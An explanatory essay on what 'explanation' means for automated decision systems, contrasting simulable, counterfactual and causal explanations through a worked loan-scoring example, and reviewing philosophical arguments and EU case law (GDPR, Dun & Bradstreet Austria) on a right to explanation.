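# Causal, counterfactual and simulable explanation as a requirement for automated decision systems

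## Automated decisions and three kinds of explanation

A learned decision system turns a person's data into a decision or a score using a rule that a computer has fitted to past data, rather than one written by a programmer. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets credit, employers use them to sort job applicants, and hospitals and public agencies use them to help allocate care and benefits. Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, describe how these systems work in two stages. A learning algorithm takes a set of past cases and returns a function, which then takes the features of a new case and returns a predicted outcome. For a lender, the past cases are records of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid, and the features are things like income and debt.

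The resulting function may be a one-line formula or a neural network with millions of fitted numbers. Many people think that those affected by its decisions deserve an explanation, and the law already requires some explanation. But "explanation" can mean three different things. An applicant who is refused a loan might want a rule simple enough to check for herself. She might want to know what would have got her the loan, or what caused the refusal. The causal explanation is the hardest of the three to define.

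### A refused loan

Suppose a lender has fitted the following rule to its records, with every amount in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income + 1.0 × savings − 0.5 × debt

The lender approves applications that score 20 or more. One applicant has an income of 40, savings of 5 and a debt of 20. Her income contributes 20 points, her savings contribute 5 and her debt takes away 10, so she scores 15 and the lender refuses her.

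Anyone with the formula and the cut-off can repeat that sum. This makes the rule a simulable model, meaning one that a person can work through by hand, from input to output, in reasonable time. A lender that used only simulable models could meet the first demand by publishing them, without writing a separate explanation.

The second demand is for a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the output to be different. The applicant fell five points short. An income of 50 would have closed the gap, as would savings of 10, a debt of 10, or various combinations of changes to the three. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), research in philosophy and the social sciences suggests that why-questions call for contrastive answers. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her. Counterfactual explanations also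 don't require a simple system, since a lender could find the same three figures by running altered applications through a program that nobody understands.

Someone who can simulate the rule can find counterfactuals by trying other inputs. But someone told only that savings of 10 would have brought approval learns very little about how the system treats anyone else, so she can't simulate the rule.

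The third demand is for a causal explanation, which identifies what produced the outcome, in the sense that intervening on it would change the outcome. "The debt" could mean a number in the lender's computer or the money she owes, and one can be a cause of the outcome when the other is not.

### What counts as working a model by hand

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave the first demand its usual form. His complaint was that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without settling what they meant, and he broke the word into parts. A model has simulatability, the strictest kind of transparency, if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense taken singly. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure: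 for a linear model, one can prove that the fitting will settle on a unique solution, and for deep neural networks one generally can't. (Researchers now also use "simulatability" for something they measure in experiments, namely how well a person or a program can predict a system's outputs, usually with and without an explanation to hand.)

The loan rule meets every criterion, but it is easy to build a model that meets only some. If the formula had five hundred inputs, each weight might still have a plain meaning, but nobody would work out the sum by hand. For this reason, Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable; a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a large tree. "Working through" a tree is also ambiguous, because it can mean following the whole tree or only one applicant's path. A tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have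 1,024 endpoints, far too many to hold in mind, but any one applicant meets only ten questions.

Decomposability can mislead in a different way. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk that includes vaccination as an input. The weight on vaccination looks easy to read, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

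*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's levels, and its experiments cap the depth of decision trees to keep them simulable. But nobody has precisely defined "reasonable". Lipton thought that the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, which is still a wide range for anyone drafting a rule.

### Causes and interventions

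Meeting the third demand requires an account of what a cause is. The most useful one here is the philosopher James Woodward's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out. Roughly, if C is a cause of E, then manipulating C in the right way changes E. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm because low air pressure produces both. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the reading doesn't cause the storm.

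Much depends on what "in the right way" means. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover because they expect to. Giving the drug led to their recovery, but not through the drug's chemistry. Woodward therefore reserves the word "intervention" for a change that meets four conditions. The change alone must fix the value of the supposed cause. It can influence the effect only through that cause. It must not result from anything that influences the effect by another path. It must also leave the effect's other causes as they were, apart from any on the path being tested.

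Critics object that Woodward's account of causation is circular, since "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Woodward accepts that the account doesn't reduce causation to something else, but replies that one can know that a change is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. This seems right, since otherwise it would be hard to see how experiments teach us anything.

A structural causal model puts the idea into equations. Each variable gets an equation that says how its direct causes, plus a term for everything unexplained, produce its value. Take weather stations, where altitude affects temperature. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) puts the drop at roughly one degree Celsius per 100 metres. If we suppose an average of 15 degrees at sea level, the model is:

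altitude = U₁

temperature = 15 − altitude/100 + U₂

where U₁ and U₂ stand for whatever the model leaves out. Now suppose someone reports that a station's average temperature is 3 degrees. One can infer that it is probably high up, somewhere around 1,200 metres. That is observing. Suppose instead that someone puts a heater beside a thermometer and brings it to 25 degrees. Nobody should conclude that the mountain has sunk. In the model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, an intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone: the second line becomes "temperature = 25", and altitude stays put. Lift the thermometer 1,000 metres in a balloon, on the other hand, and the reading drops by about ten degrees. The notation for the contrast comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y after seeing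 X at x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for its probability after setting X to x.

We can use the same equations to work out what would have happened under different conditions. A station at 1,000 metres has an average of 7 degrees, where the model without its unexplained term gives 5, so U₂ for this station is 2. If we keep U₂ at 2 and change the altitude to 500 metres, the model gives the average the station would have had there, 12 degrees. A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal usually changes some entries on the form and holds the rest fixed, without following this procedure.

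Data alone cannot provide such a model. Altitude and temperature predict each other. Schölkopf (2019) points out in *Causality for Machine Learning* that observations of two variables cannot, without further assumptions, show which one causes the other or whether something else causes both. A purely statistical model predicts well while conditions stay the same, but it does not justify predictions about interventions. Learned scoring rules are normally models of this kind; the lender's weights, for example, record what was associated with repayment among past borrowers.

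### Three causal questions

"What caused the refusal?" is therefore more than one question, and much confusion comes from answering one when somebody has asked another.

One can ask which inputs changed the model's output. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm, and observe that these numbers cause the output whatever the causal relations among the true features. Anyone with access to the system can test this by changing one input and leaving the others alone. Changing the debt from 20 to 10, for example, raises the score from 15 to 20. The experimenter sets every input, a degree of control that few experiments on people approach, so no hidden common cause can distort the result.

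One can also ask which facts in the applicant's life would change the outcome, but rerunning the model is not enough to answer this. If she uses her savings of 5 to pay off part of her debt, entering a debt of 15 and changing nothing else raises the score to 17.5. But a real repayment also empties her savings account, so the score is 20 + 0 − 7.5, or 12.5. The repayment, which the model seemed to reward, leaves her further from getting the loan. Predicting this requires knowing where the money comes from, and the formula doesn't include that information.

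Lipton cites a more serious case from medicine, in which a model predicting the risk of death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Entering "asthma" therefore lowered the model's output even though asthma itself did not protect patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat less aggressively would have removed the care that kept these patients' risk down.

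Some questions are easier to answer about the model than about the world. Watson and Floridi imagine a refused applicant who asks whether she would have fared better had she been older. If the system takes age as an input, a clerk can enter a different age and see the result. But nobody can make the applicant herself older, and philosophers disagree about whether a causal claim requires the intervention to be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests requiring only a coherent description of the intervention that lets us work out what would follow, even if the intervention is physically impossible.

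The remaining causal question is which internal steps of the model mattered. Consider two programs for the lender's rule. One subtracts debt from income, halves the result and adds savings. The other subtracts half the debt from savings and then adds half the income. Both give the same result for every applicant, so rerunning them with new inputs cannot distinguish them; that requires changing an intermediate value inside the program. The difference hardly matters for a formula, but for a neural network it is the subject of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out how the network's components work together to produce its outputs. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) regards this work as successful causal discovery on the model itself, but adds that people cannot understand a trace through billions of low-level steps until researchers group the steps into larger units.

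Karimi divides the field somewhat differently, into questions about data, models and single decisions, and argues that all of them are causal. He offers a proof that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering them. This result depends largely on his definitions, since he counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it matches what the true causal model predicts. He also classes "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about a single decision, although the answer depends on both the lender's model and the applicant's finances, as the repayment example shows.

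These distinctions matter in practice. Feature attribution methods assign each input a number, its share of the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists ways in which published applied papers have misread these numbers. Some papers treat the number as the amount the prediction would change if the input rose by one unit. Others treat it as a measure of how much the feature matters to the real-world phenomenon being modelled. No standard method supports either reading without strong extra assumptions.

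### One decision or the whole model, and whether to believe the account

A local explanation covers a single output, or a small neighbourhood of similar cases, while a global one covers the model as a whole. The distinction barely matters for the loan rule, because each extra thousand of debt lowers every applicant's score by half a point. If the fitted rule ignored debts below 10, the applicant's score would still be 15, and "each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by half a point" would still be true for her, but it would be false for someone who owes 5. *Explaining Explanations in AI* reports a similar but larger weakness in most available methods, which are at best reliable locally and misleading about the model overall. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a full global understanding, in which one person can follow the model to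 all its possible outcomes, is practical only for fairly simple models.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. With a simulable model, the rule itself is the explanation. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after the model has given its output. It is usually used for a black box, a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Many post hoc methods fit a simpler model that imitates the black box. Mittelstadt treats the imitation as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original, not as an explanation itself. Lipton says post hoc explanation is attractive because the developer gives up no predictive performance.

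Such an account can be plausible without being faithful to how the system reached its output. Suppose a second lender's system rejects people by postcode, in a city where people in the rejected districts also owe the most. An analyst who fits a simple debt rule to the system's decisions will reproduce most of them. A letter that gives high debt as the reason will sound sensible to nearly everyone who gets it, but it will be wrong, and an applicant who clears her debt and reapplies from the same address will be rejected again. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but unfaithful ones, deliberately or not. He compared this to admissions officers who credit "leadership" for choices that followed race or gender.

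Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take this worry further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if an imitation were completely faithful, people could understand the original through it, and the original would no longer be a black box. Any post hoc explanation of a real black box is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument is strong against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but weaker against narrower claims. The claim that savings of 10 would have brought approval concerns one changed application, so anyone with access to the system can check it with a single rerun, even without understanding how the system works inside.

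## Arguments for and against a duty to explain

An explanation can be useful to someone even if nobody owes it to her. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) sets out the further conditions for a right to one. A right restricts what decision-makers may do, so it has to protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and protect it better than the alternatives would. The burden it imposes also has to be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it. Few people deny that a refused applicant has some use for reasons. Most of the dispute is about whether something else would serve her as well, and whether explanations justify the burden of providing them.

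### Contesting decisions and planning around them

Vredenburgh's main example is a system called IMPACT, which Washington, D.C., introduced to evaluate its teachers after setting out to improve its schools in 2009. The city used the results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In Vredenburgh's terms they lacked informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, to adjust one's conduct to the rules, and to get mistakes put right. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

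1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they deal with powerful institutions that they can't avoid.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Providing them comes at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

She supports the first premise with the example of punishment, which most people think is legitimate only if those punished had a chance to follow the rules. The institutions people "can't avoid" include private ones that control goods people can hardly do without.

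Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017, similarly wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter the result in future. These purposes can require different information. Suppose the lender recorded the applicant's debt as 20 when she owes only 10. With the right figure she would score 20 and get the loan, and she only needs a copy of the data to find the mistake. If the figures are right but she thinks the lender counts debt too heavily, she needs to know that debt took 10 points off her score, which the data alone doesn't show. If she accepts the refusal and wants to reapply, she needs to know what to change.

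The third premise is the easiest to attack. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. Regulators could instead make lenders publish what a system is for, how often it errs and how it treats different groups. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, has also proposed such disclosures. He replies that they help people object to a system as a whole but do little for someone who thinks it got her own case wrong. This seems right, since a lender with excellent published figures may still have mishandled her application. But it doesn't answer the objection that cases needing an explanation are too rare to support a right, which is partly a question of fact.

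### Opacity and autonomy

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, defends a duty to explain that would hold even if systems were accurate and fair. He calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its outputs. He imagines GOV-1, a program that handles every application for a government job. It picks better candidates than any committee or rival program. Rejected applicants can have their cases reconsidered, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts the system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for high grades or get onto an exchange programme.

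Vaassen argues that people shape their lives partly by preparing for important decisions about them, and that they can't prepare without knowing what affects those decisions. It follows that opacity in life-changing decisions damages autonomy, even when there is nothing else wrong with them. An explanation may also have to come before the decision. A rejection letter is little use to a student who has already chosen the wrong degree, so Vaassen includes explanations of what would happen if someone were to apply.

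Vaassen asks for knowledge of robust patterns linking changes in the input to changes in the output. He would leave out fragile patterns, such as one in which a Twitter handle without numerals slightly raises the chances of one narrow group. But robust patterns aren't enough for his own purpose. "Less debt raises the score" is a robust pattern in the loan rule, yet paying off debt out of her savings would leave the applicant further from the loan. If the duty to explain rests on autonomy, people need to know the effects of the actions they can actually take. The lender may not know these effects either, so the argument supports a more demanding duty than Vaassen suggests.

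He doesn't think transparency should always take priority. Published criteria may mostly help people who can already afford to meet them, or encourage people to game them. Requiring reasons that everyone can follow may also lead experts to drop good reasons that only other experts can appreciate.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe certain duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that relying on an automated system sometimes violates those duties. On this view, a lender could wrong an applicant who never wanted an explanation.

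### Answering for mistakes

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) want explanations for the sake of accountability. They think an explanation should let an observer tell how much a given input influenced the result. It might identify the main factors, show whether changing one would have changed the decision, or show why two similar cases had different outcomes.

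Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that decision-makers should answer for errors that harm others, and that nobody can establish an error or assign blame without knowing what influenced the decision. But explanations take time and money, so society doesn't require one for everything. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't, because they make fewer errors and their time is worth more. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally owe an explanation when the decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. Where the law would require a person to explain a decision, they think an AI system should be able to explain it too; otherwise, a lender could avoid an existing obligation to explain by using software to make the decision.

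The requirement of suspicion can be hard to meet. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, asks how anyone would find out that an algorithm had wrongly denied a loan, so as to demand an explanation. Often the applicant has only the refusal, which looks like any other. Doshi-Velez and colleagues answer in part that distrust of the decision-maker can be reason enough. Company directors may be tempted to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, so society may want them to explain their decisions even when nothing looks wrong. Lawmakers could treat lenders the same way, but the duty would then cover refusals in general, and costs would rise.

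### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known argument on the other side comes from medicine. Alex London made it in 2019, and Buijsman quotes and discusses it:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work, even when nobody knows how they work.
2. An accurate but opaque model resembles such a treatment.
3. Replacing it with a less accurate model that people understand would leave some diseases undiagnosed and put other patients through needless tests.
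4. So where medicine lacks causal knowledge, doctors shouldn't put explanation ahead of accuracy.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have relied on for decades even though researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. Durán and Jongsma argue more generally that a doctor may believe a system's output if a reliable process produced it. A good test score isn't enough to make a process reliable in their sense. A program that inferred criminality from photographs of faces would fail their standard even if it scored well, because experts know that faces don't indicate criminality.

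How much less accurate simple models are is a separate, empirical question. But even if the third premise is true, the comparison with drugs has a gap. In a clinical trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, and compare the results. This shows that the drug causes relief, though not how. An accuracy score only shows that a model's predictions matched the records. The pneumonia model's predictions matched them, but acting on those predictions would still have endangered patients with asthma. The counterpart of a drug trial is a test of what happens to patients when doctors use the model. London's argument is strong for opaque systems that have passed such a test.

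London's argument is also harder to apply outside medicine, and he restricted his conclusion to fields where causal knowledge is lacking. A patient who takes a painkiller can usually tell whether it has worked, and her doctor shares her goal. But a borrower who is refused a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it, and the lender's interests partly conflict with hers.

### When a person makes the final decision

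Buijsman's reply to London grants the premise that only results matter. In high-stakes settings, a person usually combines the system's output with other evidence and then decides. Results improve only if that person follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

It is hard to weigh an automated score against other evidence without knowing the reasons for the score. If a loan officer sees a score of 15 and a file showing heavy debt, but doesn't know whether the score already reflects the debt, she may count the debt against the applicant twice. Or she may assume the system took everything into account and stop reading the file.

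Buijsman cites experiments that suggest people can rely on a system too little or too much. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the output of a system that was 86% accurate. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it, because they usually kept their own answers when the system's differed. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Those given a system with 85% accuracy did worse and spent less time on the task than those given one with 75% accuracy.

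So an accurate system doesn't automatically lead to accurate final decisions. It is less clear whether explanations would help. Buijsman admits that the usual explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in experiments, which he attributes to their failure to make the systems understandable. He also cites a few studies with better results, in which researchers designed explanations to make the output easy to check. He accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, this argument gives no reason to reject it.

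He would rather change the person's role. At one health insurer, a system approves claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. Employees who reject a claim can give the claimant their reasons. A lender could likewise approve every application that scores 20 or more and send the others to a loan officer who never sees the score. The officer could then explain each refusal even if the system remained opaque. An applicant whom the officer turns down may still ask why other applicants were approved without an officer's review.

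### Whether the duty is aimed at the right thing

Robbins thinks the duty to explain should attach to harmful acts, whoever or whatever performs them, and that calls for explainable AI wrongly attach it to the system. A parent asks a child why she hit her brother, but doesn't insist on a reason when she starts to dance. On this view, a rule that AI must be explainable would block many harmless and useful systems. Robbins mentions programs that flag suspicious card payments for the customer to confirm, and one that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The cardiac arrest program was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Another program classifies moles, and if it labels one malignant, the patient simply has a biopsy.

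The general point is sound, and Vredenburgh, like Doshi-Velez and colleagues, already ties the duty to explain to what is at stake. But some of the examples are more dangerous than they look. If the mole classifier labels a cancerous mole benign, the patient may never have a biopsy. Robbins reports a worry that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless their program detects one. He also mentions that the mole classifier performs poorly on dark skin. These problems are all reasons to measure errors, which does not require an explanation.

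Robbins also makes a more ambitious argument, which he calls a catch-22. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if people know that, they can write the rule by hand, so nobody needs machine learning where an explanation would be useful.

However, people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much each should count. Babic and colleagues give the example of a law school that agrees to admit students on college grades and an entrance test, but needs data to find the best way of combining them. Similarly, any banker could have listed income, savings and debt for the loan rule, but the weights came from past borrowers, and the result is a learned rule that anyone can follow. People can also recognise a bad consideration without having a full list of good ones, as in Robbins's example of a system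 that rejects a loan applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood of mostly dark-skinned people.

### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may not exist. Suppose a lender rejects a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. To judge whether this is fair, the applicant needs to know why loan history counts. It may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may merely correlate with being rich. The applicant wants a reason, and Taylor doubts that it even makes sense to ask an automated system for one. She adds that it may be impossible to extract from a complex system even the factors that made a difference. If it were possible, satisfying these demands would expose banks and other institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Since a right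 can't require the impossible and must justify its burdens, Taylor recommends judging systems by their outcomes, so that consistently favouring the rich is enough to condemn a system.

Her claims about impossibility seem too strong for cases like lending. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, varying the inputs is enough to find out which factors made a difference. This is easy when the inputs are income and debt, but harder when they are pixels, because someone first has to connect the pixels to concepts that people use.

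The software may have no reasons, but somebody at the bank decided to include loan history. Taylor considers this reply and answers that institutions often keep their reasons secret. But a duty to explain would require them to disclose those reasons, so their secrecy doesn't show that the duty is impossible to fulfil. If the bank included loan history only because it improved the predictions, it should say so, and the applicant could then object to that reason.

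The burden of explaining is a more serious problem, and its size depends on how much the duty includes. Outcomes can also provide evidence that explanations don't. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, but that such evidence can't settle who was at fault in a particular case. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness, autonomy and other values. It seems unlikely to serve autonomy well, since applicants can't learn from approval rates how to get a loan.

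### Justification in place of understanding

Babic and colleagues would replace the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which actually move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal judge normally reviews the reasons the trial judge gave, without asking what actually moved the trial judge. Similarly, if a program puts a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney, they would judge that position by whether it is defensible, given the patient's need, the likely benefit and fair treatment of the others. They also argue that understanding a program isn't enough to justify trusting it. A transparent program might reduce the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, and people who understood it would trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that justification is what matters, because people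 can trust paracetamol without understanding it, and what they need to know about a decision is whether it was right.

Explaining a decision doesn't make it right, but justifying it isn't enough either. Most of the people the postcode lender rejects do owe a lot, so a reviewer who asked only whether good reasons supported the refusals might approve them. An applicant who wants to plan also needs to know what actually produced the decision. Babic and colleagues acknowledge an exception even to the comparison with appeal judges, since the court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

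Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, takes a position in between. He argues that people can often judge whether a decision is justified from an explanation in everyday terms, much like those they give for their own actions. The explanation need not match the system's internal calculations, he argues, but it must let people track how the system behaves. This condition rules out blaming high debt for the postcode lender's refusals, because anyone who believed that would wrongly predict what the lender would do once the debt was gone.

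### The double-standard charge

In a 2019 paper, Zerilli and three co-authors accused critics of opaque systems of holding machines to a higher standard than people. In Vaassen's summary, they argue that human decision-makers can be just as complex and mysterious. People accept judges' rulings without understanding how judges' brains work. A hiring committee may tell a rejected candidate that her references were unconvincing, without describing what happened in its members' brains. If that is enough from people, and machines don't differ in any way that matters, then it is inconsistent to ask more of machines.

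The objection that human decision-makers are opaque too is a good one against demanding a simulable model for every decision, since nobody can simulate a loan officer. Zerilli himself classes humans with neural networks as too complex to follow. But the objection is weak against asking which inputs mattered or what would have changed the result, because people routinely answer such questions about their own decisions. Most of the arguments for a duty to explain also aren't specific to machines. Vredenburgh applies hers to any opaque bureaucracy. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, derive the right to an explanation from a general right that covers any choice that significantly affects us and that we don't understand.

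Human and automated decision-makers also probably differ in relevant ways. People are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe, and nobody can rerun a judge with one fact changed. A program can be rerun repeatedly, and its developers can have it store every step, but they have to plan for this in advance, whereas people can usually come up with reasons afterwards. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI to a similar standard as humans for the time being. That seems a sensible minimum, but it is no reason to forgo checks that are easy to perform on machines.

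### Matching explanations to purposes

Someone who wants a duty to explain should therefore say what the explanation is for. In the loan case, the main purposes call for the following:

| Purpose | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong data | No explanation, only a copy of the data | The lender entered a debt of 20, but she owes 10 |
| Disputing how the system treated her case | A causal explanation of the output | Debt took 10 points off her score |
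| Getting approved next time | A counterfactual explanation, and a causal one covering her own finances | Savings of 10 would be enough, but repaying debt out of savings makes things worse |
| Working out the result for herself | A simulable model | She has the formula and the cut-off |
| Disputing the rule itself | A justification, which none of the three kinds supplies | Why should debt count at all? |
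| Comparing the treatment of groups | No explanation, only outcome statistics | Approval rates for each group |
| Deciding whether to use the system | No explanation, only a test of results in use | Whether lending decisions improve |

A loan officer who has to combine an automated score with other evidence also needs a causal explanation of the score, so that she doesn't count a debt that the score already reflects.

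A general duty to use simulable models is the hardest to defend on these grounds, because most of the purposes can be met without such models. The best argument for it is that applicants may have good reason not to trust the lender. An applicant who is told that savings of 10 would have brought approval has to take this on faith, unless she or an independent examiner can run the system. If she has the formula, she can check the claim herself, but she would still have to rely on the lender's word or an audit to confirm that the lender uses that formula.

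Students and others who are planning years ahead need much less detail than that. They mainly need to know the rules and which factors usually matter. Vredenburgh's proposal includes population-level causal explanations. For some decisions, a guarantee about the procedure is better than any explanation. For example, nobody can say why one lottery ticket won rather than another, but the losers have no complaint as long as the draw followed the rules.

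## What the law requires

The leading European case on explaining automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which specialises in credit assessments, had made this one. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her how it had reached the result. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

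The company had told CK little that helped her. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit, but the phone operator had evidently received a different assessment. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to give her.

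### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

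Neither article mentions an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, and that recitals guide the interpretation of EU law without creating rights themselves. It was therefore debatable whether the right existed.

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result, because they can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the Polish one stresses importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

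An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get much more: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. With these she could have tried to recompute her score, much as the loan applicant can with the lender's rule. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it had really used the formula it gave her.

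The Court didn't require any such list. It held in paragraph 59 that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is a concise and intelligible explanation. However, an organisation must still explain the calculation even if it is complex.

The Court objected to the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula", which doesn't stop lenders from disclosing simple ones. The loan rule has three terms, so a lender would probably comply if it sent the applicant the rule with her own figures filled in and told her she fell five points short. But a lender with a black box doesn't have to replace it with a simulable model if it can explain the decision in some other way.

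In paragraph 62 the Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. It is unclear how many variations the company would have to describe. A statement such as "Savings of 10 would have been enough" covers only one, and the applicant would learn far more from a table showing how each extra thousand of income, savings or debt changes the score. The Court was also only telling one national court what it could accept for one kind of profiling.

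Whatever its form, the explanation must be faithful, because the law requires it to describe what the organisation "actually applied". The postcode lender couldn't comply by telling people that they owe too much. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score CK had received differed from the one used against her, she was entitled to learn why.

The duty covers only the organisation's own procedure. A lender can correctly say that a debt of 10 would have led to approval, even if repaying debt out of savings would leave the applicant worse off. The Court did not require companies to work out how changing one part of a person's life would affect the rest.

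### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that national law can't decide the outcome in advance like this. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit an explanation, but the GDPR's recitals rule out "a refusal to provide all information".

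This partly relieves applicants of having to trust the lender's explanation, because an independent body can examine the material behind it. But that happens only when there is a dispute, and disputes are slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the first Austrian court decided in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### Who has to explain

CK pursued the company that scored her, although the phone operator turned her down. An earlier ruling, from December 2023, supports this approach. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. As Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) summarise the ruling in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, calculating such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company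 that receives it relies on it decisively when choosing whether to offer, continue or end a contract. Otherwise the bureau could say that it only supplied a number, and the lender could say that it didn't know how the number was calculated.

The GDPR leaves a gap in the right to an explanation when a person makes the decision. If a lender adopted Buijsman's proposal, every refusal would come from an officer who never saw the score, so a refused applicant would probably have no claim under Article 15(1)(h). A company can't avoid the duty to explain just by putting an employee's name on a refusal letter. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the employee must have the training and authority to depart from the system's proposal.

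### The Dutch authority's draft guidance

Companies need more detailed instructions than the Court gave. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. The authority accepted comments until 26 May and planned to revise the draft before issuing a final version.

*Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes two explanations that organisations would owe. Everyone should get a general explanation without asking, usually before the decision, covering which kinds of data matter and their overall weight. This would help people planning ahead, like Vaassen's student. Anyone who asks should also get a specific explanation, covering the data used in their case, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data relate to the decision.

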